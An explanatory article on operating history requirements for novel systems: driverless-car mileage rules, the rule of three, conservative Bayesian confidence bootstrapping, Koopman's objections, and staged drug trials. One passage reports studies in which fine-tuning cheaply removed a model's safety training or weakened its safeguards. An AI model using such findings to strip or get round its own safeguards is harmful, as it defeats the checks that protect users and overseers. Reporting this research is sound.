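# Operating history requirements for novel AI systems

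## What is an operating history requirement?

An operating history requirement is a rule that a new system must build up a specified record of real use, under limits and while someone logs its failures, before an authority certifies it or its maker releases it more widely. This record, the system's operating history, covers how much people used the system, under what conditions, and what went wrong. The amount of use is called the exposure. For example, the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* bars a company from putting a driverless car into general service until it has tested the car for at least 50,000 miles on public roads. Drug regulators and aviation authorities have similar rules, and AI developers release their models in stages that look somewhat similar.

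The case for such rules is that people may not be able to learn enough about a system before it is used. Engineers can check conventional software by reading it line by line, and can sometimes prove that it has certain properties. These methods work much less well for a driverless car because it depends on machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, conclude that arguments for the safety of such cars must rely on evidence from driving, first simulated and then real.

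### Testing, staged rollout and a required record

Three practices come before full release, and people often run them together.

Testing before use happens in a laboratory, in a simulator or on a closed track. It can be very thorough and doesn't expose the public to harm. But the testers choose the situations, so the results cover only those they thought of. Their conclusions can also be badly wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) give the examples of the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant, both from fields where long and costly checks come before any permission to operate.

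A staged rollout puts the system into real use with successively larger groups. A company might offer a new chatbot to one user in a hundred on Monday, to one in ten on Thursday and to everybody the week after. It will probably learn something along the way, and it may stop if it gets many complaints. But nobody has fixed how much trouble-free use there must be before Thursday's step, or what would cancel it. The developer sets the steps and can change them. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, count staged release among the decisions that a developer makes about its own product.

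An operating history requirement prevents an AI system from moving to a stage of wider use until its operating record reaches a stated size and someone has reviewed it. In a staged rollout without this requirement, a company can launch on the planned date even if the record is short. A company can adopt the requirement voluntarily, but it can then also waive it.

### The choices every such rule makes

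An operating history requirement has to specify the unit of exposure, how much exposure is needed, the conditions of use, which events count as failures, who checks the record, and what resets it to zero.

The unit used to measure operating history determines which amounts of experience count as equal. The unit is usually miles for cars, flight hours for aircraft and patients for drug trials. A mile on an empty road adds as much to a mileage total as a mile past a school in the rain. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, instead count scenarios, meaning short traffic situations. For an AI model, the obvious candidates are conversations and tasks, but neither is uniform. One conversation may be a request for a recipe and the next a programming job that lasts all afternoon.

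The amount of operating history required should depend on how rare the failure needs to be. For the rarest and worst failures, this would mean driving farther than any test fleet could, so a minimum that companies can meet will fall well short of proving that those failures are rare enough.

The operating conditions are the places, users, tasks and circumstances in which people use the system. Engineers of driverless cars call the conditions for which they designed a car its "operational design domain". Fifty thousand miles driven in one sunny suburb would be poor evidence of how a car would perform in a snowy city. How often each condition occurs also matters, so a list of permitted conditions is not enough. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give an example, with illustrative figures, of a car that drives in one city all year. Adverse scenarios make up 14% of its driving in autumn and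 winter and 9% in spring and summer. The car and the road network stay the same, but a record from the summer alone would make the car look safer than it is in January.

The definition of a failure is the most open to dispute. Bishop and colleagues list several options: a deadly accident, any accident, a breach of a preset safety margin, or any failure that could have led to an accident. They note that the last is normally preferable in safety work. However, logs reliably record only serious accidents, so an analyst may have to use those. A wide definition that includes hard braking or a car stalled in traffic yields far more data, but someone must then show that the frequent minor events are related to the rare serious ones. The definition also affects how to read a "failure-free record", which means that nobody observed the defined failure during the period, a weaker claim than that nothing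 went wrong. A rule may also set a minimum amount of exposure without setting a maximum number of failures. Under California's rule, for example, companies report collisions and several less serious events, and the department judges whether the risk is unreasonable.

Toh and Jain compare three candidates for deciding how freely the public should have access to an AI system. Developers can assess their own systems quickly, but nobody verifies the results. Regulators have authority but tend to be slow and to draw coarse distinctions. They prefer the third candidate, an independent evaluation body. Choosing who should check a system's record of use involves much the same trade-off, with the added problem that the developer usually holds the data.

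A failure or a change can reset the record to zero. In Bishop and colleagues' method, an early accident removes all the confidence built up so far. If the target is less than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, an accident in the first 100,000 is a very strong alarm signal. Changes are harder to write rules for. The California DMV requires another 25,000 miles before a company may make certain changes, such as taking its cars onto a new type of road, but its list of changes that require a new application does not include software updates.

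### The circularity, and the usual way round it

An operating history requirement makes permission to operate depend on a system's operating record, but a system can build that record only by operating. Read literally, such a requirement would permanently keep every new system out of use.

The usual answer is to allow a little operation on weaker evidence, under supervision, and to let the results justify somewhat more. Bishop and colleagues call this "confidence bootstrapping" and calculate how fast operation can justifiably expand. In one of their examples, a developer has completed simulations and closed-track tests, and the person who must decide is 80% confident that the car will have no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres. That person also wants at least a 90% chance of no mishap during each period of testing. If one test car then gets through a month without a mishap,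 that justifies running three cars the next month, and the fleet can grow to nine the month after that. The first car has no operating record when it starts, so the decision to allow it depends entirely on the earlier tests and on whatever limits would contain the damage if those tests were misleading.

Supervision is the most important of the limits. The California DMV requires test drivers to know the limitations of the car's technology and be able to drive the car safely themselves in all the conditions of the test. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must test with a safety driver and then without one before they can apply for commercial service, and they must meet the mileage minimum in each testing phase.

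However, a collision-free log from supervised operation reflects the performance of the car and the safety driver together, because the driver may have grabbed the wheel in time to avoid a collision. Somebody still has to find out how the car performs without that protection.

The safety engineer Philip Koopman objected to the bootstrapping argument in the talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), saying that building up permission from mishap-free testing alone exposes other road users to undue risk, and that phased releases of software updates have the same fault. Even a fairly dangerous car would usually complete a few thousand miles without a mishap, so the early stages rest on very little evidence, and the people who bear the risk never agreed to it. Koopman would have developers bootstrap from the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough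 for a stated use. Permission would then depend on reasoning about why the car should be safe. Bishop and colleagues also need such reasoning, since their method cannot start without some prior confidence, but they disagree with Koopman about how much weight to give a short clean record after that.

### AI models and how they change

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with a program that uses them to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. In training, the developer's computers repeatedly adjust the weights using an enormous body of text, images or other data, so no programmer writes the model's behaviour by hand. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more deliberately chosen set of examples, which might teach the model to follow requests or refuse dangerous ones. It has become a main source of improvement. According to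 heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on that year's International AI Safety Report, gains in ability increasingly come from refinement after the initial training.

A model's behaviour can also change when its weights don't. A business that builds a product on a model usually places standing instructions before the user's text, and changing one sentence in them can affect every reply. Connected tools matter at least as much, because a model with access to a web browser, a company's email or a payment system can act on a wrong answer.

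Small changes to a model can have large effects, some of them unintended. Toh and Jain review experiments in which researchers used fine-tuning to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. Other researchers found that even fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken a model's safeguards. After such changes, an evaluation of the original model was no longer a reliable way to judge the altered one.

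Unlike a car, which has one job, the models at issue here are general-purpose. The same model may draft a contract, debug a program and answer a patient's questions. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that what such systems can do depends on context, the wording of requests, the tools attached and the other systems that use their output. This makes the operating conditions very hard to list in advance. Success in one use also doesn't reliably carry over to another. According to heise online's account of the International AI Safety Report, general-purpose models could excel at complex work and still fail at simple tasks such as counting objects.

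Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model before releasing it to outsiders, or without releasing it at all, for example to write the company's software. This produces a limited record, because the developer's own staff are the only users and the tasks are their own.

A model update is any change to the model or the software around it that can alter its behaviour, from a reworded instruction to a newly trained model. When a developer hosts a model on its own machines, users reach it over the internet and get the updated version with their next request, without installing anything, unless the developer phases the change in or keeps the old version available. This is a safety advantage because the developer can patch or withdraw the model within hours, but a system with millions of users can also become a different system overnight. When people download a model's weights, each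 copy stays the same until its holder alters it, and the developer cannot repair the copies or see how people have changed them.

### One record, one version

An operating history describes the version that produced it, under the conditions in which it ran, and the next version may behave differently. Bishop and colleagues assume in their calculation that the chance of failure stays the same, which they say is certain only if neither the vehicle nor its use changes. They think this condition is realistic for a truck in a mine or a crane in a factory, where engineers traditionally avoid changing critical parts because each change undermines confidence that was expensive to build. For cars sold to the public, they expect it to hold only for the short periods between upgrades. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues likewise treat a software update or retraining as a change that puts the old evidence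 in doubt. Their own 2026 method deals with changes in the system's surroundings, and they leave changes to the system itself for future work.

AI developers release new models every few months and adjust existing ones in between. They often have good reason to, because the operating record has revealed a fault that needs repair. But the repair is itself an update, and Bishop and colleagues warn that with machine learning, developers cannot assume an attempt to remove a defect will make failures rarer. The failure rate may instead rise and fall from one version to the next.

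## How much does a record without failures prove?

The best result a period of operation can give is that nobody observes a failure while the system and its surroundings stay the same. Even that is weak evidence about rare events.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the system fails on any one trial, where a trial might be a mile, a flight or a conversation. The chance of getting through one trial without a failure is 1 − p. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n of them in a row is (1 − p)^n. A system with a high p would probably have failed by now. To find how high p could be before a clean record became surprising, take "surprising" to mean a chance of 5% and solve

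(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n.

If a system has had no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for any n above 30. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a disastrous complication can rule out only complication rates above about 3%. After one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

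The result is an upper bound on the failure rate, and the true rate may be far lower, or zero. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that "95% confidence" in this bound means that if the true rate were above it, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below the bound. That claim would require some view, formed before the system ran, of how likely it was to be safe.

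### Miles and conversations

A record of 50,000 miles without a crash, the distance in California's rule, rules out only crash rates above 3 per 50,000 miles, or about one every 17,000 miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, puts the average for American drivers at 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or about one every 530,000 miles. The clean record is therefore compatible with a car that crashes thirty times as often as people do. The requirement would also let many bad cars pass, since a car with ten times the human crash rate has a 39% chance of completing 50,000 miles without a crash.

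Deaths are much rarer than crashes. Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A commercial fleet of thousands would cover it much sooner, but would already be operating among the public.

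Even this is the easy case, because it assumes that nobody dies. A car as safe as the average driver would be involved in an average of three deaths over 275 million miles, so it would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without one. To have a 90% chance, it would have to be about 28 times safer than the average driver. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, over 8.8 billion miles. The same 100 cars would take 400 years to drive that far.

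Rates of more frequent events can be tested with much less driving. At the human rates for reported injuries and crashes, a few million miles without one would be enough. But the human rates are uncertain, because many minor crashes go unreported. Kalra and Paddock say the true crash rate may be 382 per 100 million miles, twice the reported rate.

The same arithmetic works for an AI model if conversations can serve as trials. One million conversations without a harmful answer still leave open a rate as high as three per million. For a service that handles 100 million conversations a day, that would be 300 harmful answers a day. To bring the bound down to one a day, the developer would need 300 million conversations without one. Collecting them takes three days if every user is on the new model, but then the whole public already has it. If only one user in a hundred is on it, the developer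 needs 300 days and will probably have replaced the model by then. Somebody also has to check the conversations, because a harmful answer that nobody notices is recorded as a success. The calculation also assumes that failures are random, which isn't true when people are trying to cause them.

### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

The problem predates driverless cars. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) starts from the requirement that critical equipment in airliners fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

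They considered an observer who begins with no opinion about the software and watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. Under their way of representing ignorance, the chance that it survives a further t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for a given time without failure has only an even chance of running that long again without failure. After 1,000 hours without failure, for example, it has an even chance of completing another 1,000. Establishing an even chance of a billion hours without failure would therefore take a billion hours without failure, which a thousand copies running around the clock would need 114 years to accumulate.

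An observer who starts with an opinion about the software's reliability can draw a stronger conclusion, but that conclusion depends mostly on the opinion. In one example, someone wants to conclude that the software has an even chance of running for a million hours without a failure, but can test it for only 1,000 hours. That person essentially has to believe the conclusion before the test begins.

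Repairing faults as they appear improves reliability more slowly as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failure data from tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. This is probably because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving many that each cause failures very rarely. In some large systems they cite, about a third of the faults would each produce an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

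They also found limits in the other evidence a developer might offer. Mathematical proofs concern a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Backup versions written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A developer's past successes are only weak evidence. If all n products built with a method have succeeded, and one had no prior opinion of the method, the probability that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten successes.

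People later credited the paper with setting a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can show about software. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied having set one in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back after twenty years. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for. They wrote that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but that the doubt was now about whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program that checked the results could recognise a failure. They thought the basic message still held.

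### Prior confidence and the worst case

If a record is too short to settle the matter, it has to be combined with whatever else there is reason to believe. Bayesian inference, the standard way to do this, starts with how probable each possible failure rate seemed beforehand (the "prior") and adjusts those probabilities based on the record. A clean record lowers the probability of high failure rates and raises that of low ones.

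It is hard to justify a choice of prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Engineers may have good grounds for being 90% confident that a braking system has no dangerous fault, but they seldom have grounds for a complete prior. Zhao and colleagues point out that assessors often choose one for its mathematical convenience. This may do no harm when the data include plenty of failures, but when there are none, the conclusion can depend heavily on the prior.

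*Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) shows that pessimistic starting assumptions about failure probability can still lead to a wildly optimistic conclusion. Suppose an assessor gives the system a 50% chance of having no dangerous fault and, if it has one, treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This sounds very pessimistic, because it implies that a faulty system fails on half of its trials on average. But systems that bad fail almost at once, so after just 99 trials without a failure, the assessor would be 99% sure that the system had no dangerous fault.

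Conservative Bayesian inference does not require the assessor to specify a full prior. The assessor states only what there is reason to believe, such as a single probability c that the system has no dangerous fault. Many priors fit that statement, so the method finds the one that gives the most pessimistic prediction and reports that prediction.

In this case, Strigini and Povyakalo proved, the worst prior is very simple. With probability c the system never fails, and with probability 1 − c it fails on each trial with some fixed probability q. After n clean trials, the chance of getting through the next t without a failure is

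[c + (1 − c)(1 − q)^(n + t)] / [c + (1 − c)(1 − q)^n]

and one chooses the q that makes this as small as possible. That q lies somewhere in the middle. If q were high, a faulty system would have failed already and the clean record would have exposed it. If q were tiny, the fault would hardly matter in the next period either. The dangerous system is the one just good enough to have got this far.

Suppose c = 92% and the next period will contain five times as much use as the record so far. At the worst value of q, a faulty system would have had a 69% chance of producing the clean record, and has only a 16% chance of getting through the next period without failing. The record raises the probability that the system has no fault from 92% to about 94%. Multiplying the remaining 6% or so by the 84% chance that a faulty system fails in the next period gives a risk of just under 5%. The assessor can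 therefore be 95% confident of no failure in the next period, but most of that confidence was there before the system ran.

Prior knowledge can greatly reduce the driving required. Bishop and colleagues report that an assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than the target needs 69 million miles instead of the 275 million. But Strigini noted in the talk *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs* (2021) that with only 10% prior confidence, the method requires more miles than the classical calculation.

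*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a paper on estimating the chance of events that have not yet happened, argues against this kind of caution. It recommends putting all the available information into the prior and reporting the whole range of uncertainty that results. It warns that deliberately cautious bounds can backfire when someone uses them in later decisions. Strigini and Povyakalo accept part of this. They call pessimism a two-edged sword that may leave a prediction useless, and they warn that the worst-case prior for one question is not the worst case for another. They say an assessor with strong reasons for a particular prior should use it. Comparing the result with the worst case then shows how much of the answer depends on that prior.

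### Growing a fleet step by step

A short record can still support a claim about a new system's next few months, though not enough to certify it for its whole life. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) offers this as an explanation of how aircraft certification could make sense. A new type may have made only about 1,000 test flights, while all the aircraft of that type may eventually make 100 million or more. On the day of certification, people need confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet's operation, and those six months then become evidence for the next six.

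Bishop and colleagues turned the idea into a schedule, and the table gives some of their results. Each row is an amount of further use, as a multiple of the mishap-free use so far. The last three columns give the prior confidence needed to reach 90%, 95% or 99% confidence that this further use will also be free of mishaps.

| Further use ÷ past use | Further time ÷ past time, if the fleet grows linearly | Prior needed for 90% | Prior needed for 95% | Prior needed for 99% |
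|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.05 | 89% | 95% | 99% |
| 10 | 2.32 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 1.45 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 1 | 0.41 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 26% | 50% | 86% |

In the top row, the prior is almost equal to the conclusion. The record adds practically nothing when someone wants assurance about a hundred times as much use as there has been. It adds most in the lower rows, where the claim is modest.

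For a fleet of constant size, use grows in proportion to calendar time. With 92% prior confidence, a mine operator whose driverless trucks have run for one year without failures can be 95% confident that the next five years will also be without failures. After five years without failures, the operator can be equally confident about the remaining 25 years of a planned 30-year life.

A growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. If a factory adds the same number of vehicles every month, the total distance driven grows with the square of the time elapsed. The record supports five times as much further driving as it covers, so the total may grow to six times its present size. That takes √6, or about 2.45, times the time elapsed so far, so the future period is about 1.45 times as long as the past one. One year without failures therefore supports confidence in roughly another year and a half, at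 any constant production rate.

A record without failures covers less time once mass production begins. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, five vehicles run for two years without a mishap. Those 120 vehicle-months support confidence in another 600, which would last ten years for the five test vehicles alone but only about ten months once the factory starts adding ten vehicles a month. If the developer adds only three a month for the first year and then moves to ten, the period of confidence never falls below 15.4 months. A regulator could use this calculation to limit how fast a fleet grows.

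The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot released to one user in a hundred for three days and then to one in ten for four days. The second stage contains about thirteen times as much use as the first. To be 95% confident of no serious failure in the second stage, the developer would need to have been more than 93% confident before anyone used the chatbot.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula applies only while the failure rate stays constant, so it doesn't hold across most upgrades. Determining whether a developer can count some of the earlier record after a change requires separate mathematics.

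The rule of three also requires trials that are close to independent. Bishop and colleagues consider this a tolerable approximation when mishaps are rare. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a monitor that repeatedly decides whether a car should brake. They call independence approximate at best, because one decision follows another in the same traffic. AI conversations can be even less independent. If a thousand people ask a chatbot to summarize the same news story, their requests are closer to one trial than to a thousand. If a million conversations fell into 10,000 clusters of near-identical requests, counting each cluster as one trial would raise the rule-of-three bound from three failures per million to 300.

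A record without failures is evidence of future reliability only if future use resembles past use. A single test car cannot sample all the regions where the later fleet will drive, so the resemblance is weakest at the start, when the decisions are hardest. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the same operating system could be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to calculate its reliability at one site from its reliability at the other. In *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Popov (2026) presented models that treat a car's operating conditions separately and distinguish a fleet's average safety from that of a particular car.

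The record also has to distinguish between kinds of failure. A braking monitor can fail by missing a danger or by braking unnecessarily, and these are not equally bad. Salako and Muhammad found that when a log doesn't record which kind of failure occurred, even an analyst who tries to use it conservatively can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Events are sometimes hard to classify, because if the car brakes and nothing happens, someone has to work out what would have happened had it not braked.

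The table's most important assumption is the prior probability that the system has no dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that a substantial prior is not generally plausible for driverless cars, whose control functions are complex and depend heavily on machine learning. They think it might be plausible for a simple safety monitor, such as a laser sensor that triggers the brakes when a vehicle approaches a fixed obstacle too fast, if the vehicle operates in a closed and predictable place. City traffic is too complicated for such a simple monitor, and one cautious enough to catch every danger would keep stopping the car.

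They suggest replacing "no fault" with "a failure rate below some very small bound". This works for a short time, while the fleet is too small for the bound to matter, and it is how they justify starting with a few test cars. But if the assessor's bound was one failure in 1,000 trials, the worst-case prediction stays at one in 1,000 even after a billion clean trials, because the method assumes that the system is as bad as the stated belief permits. To improve the prediction, the developer needs new evidence from another source.

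The answer depends heavily on this prior. With a prior of 92%, a clean record supports 95% confidence that five times as much further use will be free of failures. If the right prior is 50%, the same record supports only 65% confidence for that much use, and 95% confidence for a fifth as much use as there has been so far. A general-purpose AI model certainly makes some mistakes, so even a 50% prior is believable only if the dangerous failure is defined very narrowly. According to Bishop and colleagues' results, with a prior of 7%, a million clean conversations would support 95% confidence that the next 40,000 will also be clean.

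Even an acceptable car will have an accident eventually. If its true rate is exactly one accident per 100 million kilometres, it has a 10% chance of an accident within the first 10 million and a 50% chance by 70 million. An accident at that stage might mean that the car is bad or that an acceptable car was unlucky, and Bishop and colleagues say that their method cannot yet distinguish between these cases. Zhao and colleagues have extended the conservative approach to records with a few failures, but only for judging whether the failure rate is below a target, not for the fleet schedule.

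### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman's objection about undue risk to road users applies to more than adding up miles. The slides for his talk *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022) list three schemes: adding up miles, deploying in phases, and "probably perfect" arguments, which start, as the table above does, from a high probability that the system has no dangerous fault. Koopman concludes that none of them will work as their users hope, and that removing the safety driver to find out whether the car is safe is itself unsafe.

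Judging by road death figures, a car a hundred times as deadly as the average driver has about a 90% chance of completing its first 100,000 miles without killing anyone. The assessor's choice of confidence level also sets how much risk other people may face. At 95%, pedestrians and other drivers face up to a one in twenty chance of a mishap in each period.

In the talk, Koopman proposed building on the safety case instead. Koopman (2021) had already described the measurements this would involve, called "safety performance indicators". Each indicator tests a claim that the safety case relies on. Examples are how often the car intrudes on the space it should leave around pedestrians, how often it fails to detect an object, how often several sensors fail together, and how many defects inspections find. If the safety case relies on the car seldom coming too close to pedestrians and the data show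 otherwise, the developer learns that the argument is wrong, possibly before anyone gets hurt.

Claims about indicators can also be tested in far fewer miles than claims about deaths. Suppose a safety case claims that the car intrudes on a pedestrian's space less than once in 10,000 miles. By the rule of three, 30,000 miles without an intrusion are enough to test the claim at 95% confidence, while a claim about deaths would take hundreds of millions. The weak point is inferring the risk of deaths from the indicators. A car could keep a perfect distance from every pedestrian it detects and still kill one it fails to detect, and a safety case may omit an important hazard. Littlewood and Strigini's doubts about proofs, good methods and past successes apply to a safety case as much as to any other argument made before operation.

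Strigini, who helped devise the method, replied that the calculation lets decision-makers limit the risk to the public because it shows when growth would be too fast. Another reply is that developers already expand in steps after a period without accidents, so the choice is often between calculation and intuition. To calculate, they must state their assumptions, which others can then challenge. Strigini also cited a RAND estimate that soon introducing cars that cut deaths by 10% would save more lives over 30 years than waiting for cars that cut them by 90%, but noted that the public may dislike having the risk moved from one group of people to another.

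These replies are good arguments against a company expanding by intuition. They do less to address the lack of consent, because somebody else still chooses the risk, however well it is calculated. The two sides are closer on the prior than they sound. Bishop and colleagues thank Koopman for comments on their paper and say that their work fits into Koopman's approach of updating a safety case from operation. They also agree that a car dependent on machine learning cannot just start from a high probability of perfection. With a prior of 50%, their table limits the next period to a fifth as much use as all the previous periods combined, at 95% confidence. A developer who wants to triple the fleet has to raise the prior first, and the evidence for doing so would have to come from the kind of safety case that Koopman wants.

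## How do drug trials stage exposure, and what do they miss?

Drug developers face the same circularity as makers of driverless cars, because they cannot learn how people react to a new drug without giving it to people. They handle this by running a series of trials, each usually larger than the last. Unlike a mileage record, their trials also include a comparison group of similar people who did not take the drug.

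### The phases

In the United States, a company must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it gives a new drug to anyone. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, the application contains animal data, manufacturing information, the trial plan and any results from earlier human use. The agency has 30 days to review it. Like the people around the first test car, the first volunteers therefore depend on other kinds of earlier evidence.

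The FDA gives these typical figures for what follows:

| Phase | People | Length | Main question | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | What does the body do with the drug, and how much can it tolerate? | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Does the drug seem to work, and what are its common short-term side effects? | About 33% |
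| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 25% to 30% |
| 4 (after approval) | Several thousand | Varies | What did the earlier trials miss? | |

Phase 1 volunteers are often healthy, though cancer drugs are tested in people who have that cancer. Researchers study the side effects of increasing doses, so exposure grows in dose as well as in the number of people. From Phase 2 on, participants have the disease the drug is meant to treat. Phase 3 provides most of the safety data.

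By the FDA's percentages, only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter Phase 1 get past Phase 3.

The conditions for moving to the next phase are looser than a mileage minimum. eCFR's *Phases of an investigation*, the online text of the federal regulation, calls for enough information from Phase 1 to design a scientifically valid Phase 2 trial, and for preliminary evidence that the drug works before Phase 3. It gives typical numbers of participants but doesn't set a number that qualifies a drug for the next phase, and the phases may overlap. The company sends the FDA its new trial plans during the process. The hardest test comes at the end, when the company must convince the agency that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks.

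The FDA can stop a trial in any phase by ordering a "clinical hold", which it can do by telephone. The FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists the grounds, which include unreasonable risk to participants, unqualified investigators and too little information to judge the risk. In Phases 2 and 3, the agency can also stop a trial whose design is clearly too poor to meet its objectives, since participants would be taking a risk for nothing. After a hold is ordered, the company must stop recruiting and normally has to take existing participants off the drug, and it cannot resume until the agency agrees. If the FDA terminates the whole programme, the eCFR requires the company to end every trial of the drug and recall or otherwise dispose of unused supplies.

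The company can also abandon a trial, and the ethics committee that approved it can stop it by withdrawing approval. Many large trials also have an independent committee that reviews the results as they come in and can recommend stopping early. The researchers themselves do not look at these interim results.

### Why the first doses go to one person at a time

On 13 March 2006, six healthy young men in London received TGN1412, an antibody that TeGenero was developing for leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. It gave an unusually powerful signal to immune cells called T cells. All six soon had a life-threatening "cytokine storm", a flood of the molecules that immune cells use to signal to each other. Some suffered permanent injury, according to *Living in LALA land*, a review of research on antibody design.

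The drug had already been tested extensively in animals. *TGN1412*, a review of the disaster, lists what went wrong. Monkeys had released low levels of cytokines, which should have prompted more caution. The developers had done too few laboratory tests on human material. They had also set the first human dose at a fraction of the amount they predicted would be harmless, but that prediction was badly wrong, perhaps because the antibody's target differs slightly between monkeys and people. In Bayesian terms, their prior confidence was far too high, and there was no human record yet to correct it.

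Staff had also given all six men the drug in quick succession, before the danger was clear. If they had treated one man and waited a day, they would probably have injured one man instead of six.

An expert group led by Sir Gordon Duff investigated, and its recommendations considerably influenced later first-in-human trials. The FDA now lists simultaneous dosing as an example of grounds for a clinical hold when a drug has a high potential for an unpredictable acute reaction. The agency is still developing guidance on choosing a starting dose and issued a draft in June 2026, according to *FDA Releases Three Draft Guidances on Drug and Biologic Development* (2026), a notice from AABB, an association for blood and cell therapies.

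Treating one person at a time limits the damage from harms that are both likely and quick. If a drug injures half the people who take it, the chance that six people in a row will escape injury is less than 2%. But if it injures one person in a thousand, all six will almost certainly be fine. Waiting a day also won't reveal an injury that takes a year to appear.

### How many people are enough?

Finding rarer and slower harms takes more people and more time. ICH E1, an international guideline from the mid-1990s, gives minimum numbers of participants for testing drugs that people will take for more than six months to treat non-life-threatening conditions. The FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) still refers companies to it.

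The European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995) calls for about 1,500 people in total to take the drug during development. Of these, 300 to 600 should take it for six months and 100 for at least a year. The reasoning is that most side effects first appear within a few months. The six-month group is meant to detect delayed effects that occur in roughly 0.5% to 5% of patients, and the one-year group is meant to detect any that take longer to appear. According to the guideline, the size of the one-year group is largely a judgement, based partly on what is practical.

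For the one-year group, the guideline applies the rule of three. If none of the 100 people has a serious side effect, the true rate over a year is probably no more than 3%. The same arithmetic works for the other groups. The last three columns of this table give the chance that at least one person in the group has a side effect, depending on how common it is.

| Group | Highest rate consistent with no cases (95% confidence) | Affects 1 in 100 | Affects 1 in 1,000 | Affects 1 in 10,000 |
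|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 people in all | 1 in 500 | Over 99% | 78% | 14% |
| 600 for six months | 1 in 200 | Over 99% | 45% | 6% |
| 300 for six months | 1 in 100 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 100 for a year | 1 in 33 | 63% | 10% | 1% |

A side effect that affects one person in 10,000 has an 86% chance of not occurring among the 1,500 trial participants. If a million people then take the drug, it will affect about 100 of them. The guideline states that trials before approval are not expected to characterise events rarer than one in 1,000. Slow harms are even harder to detect. If a side effect appears only in the second half of the first year and affects one patient in 100, the one-year group has more than a one in three chance of containing no case.

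Even these figures are optimistic, because they hold only if somebody recognises a case when it occurs. A strange rash is easy to recognise, but it is much harder to notice that a drug causes more of something that happens anyway. Suppose 1% of patients have a heart attack each year without the drug and 2% with it. Among 100 people treated for a year, there would be an average of two heart attacks instead of one, and nobody could tell the difference from chance.

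The minimums also depend on the drug and the disease. The guideline calls for more people if animal tests or related drugs suggest that harm may appear late or grow worse. More may also be needed if the benefit is small or if healthy people will take the drug as a precaution, while fewer may be enough if the disease is rare. Japan accepted as few as 500 people because it required monitoring after approval, in effect trading some evidence before release for closer monitoring afterwards.

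### What approval misses

To measure how often safety problems emerge after approval, Downing and colleagues (2017) studied all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They followed the drugs until February 2017 and counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American drug label) and public safety communications from the FDA. Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017) reported that 32% of the drugs had at least one such event over a median of 11.7 years. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, longer than most Phase 3 trials last.

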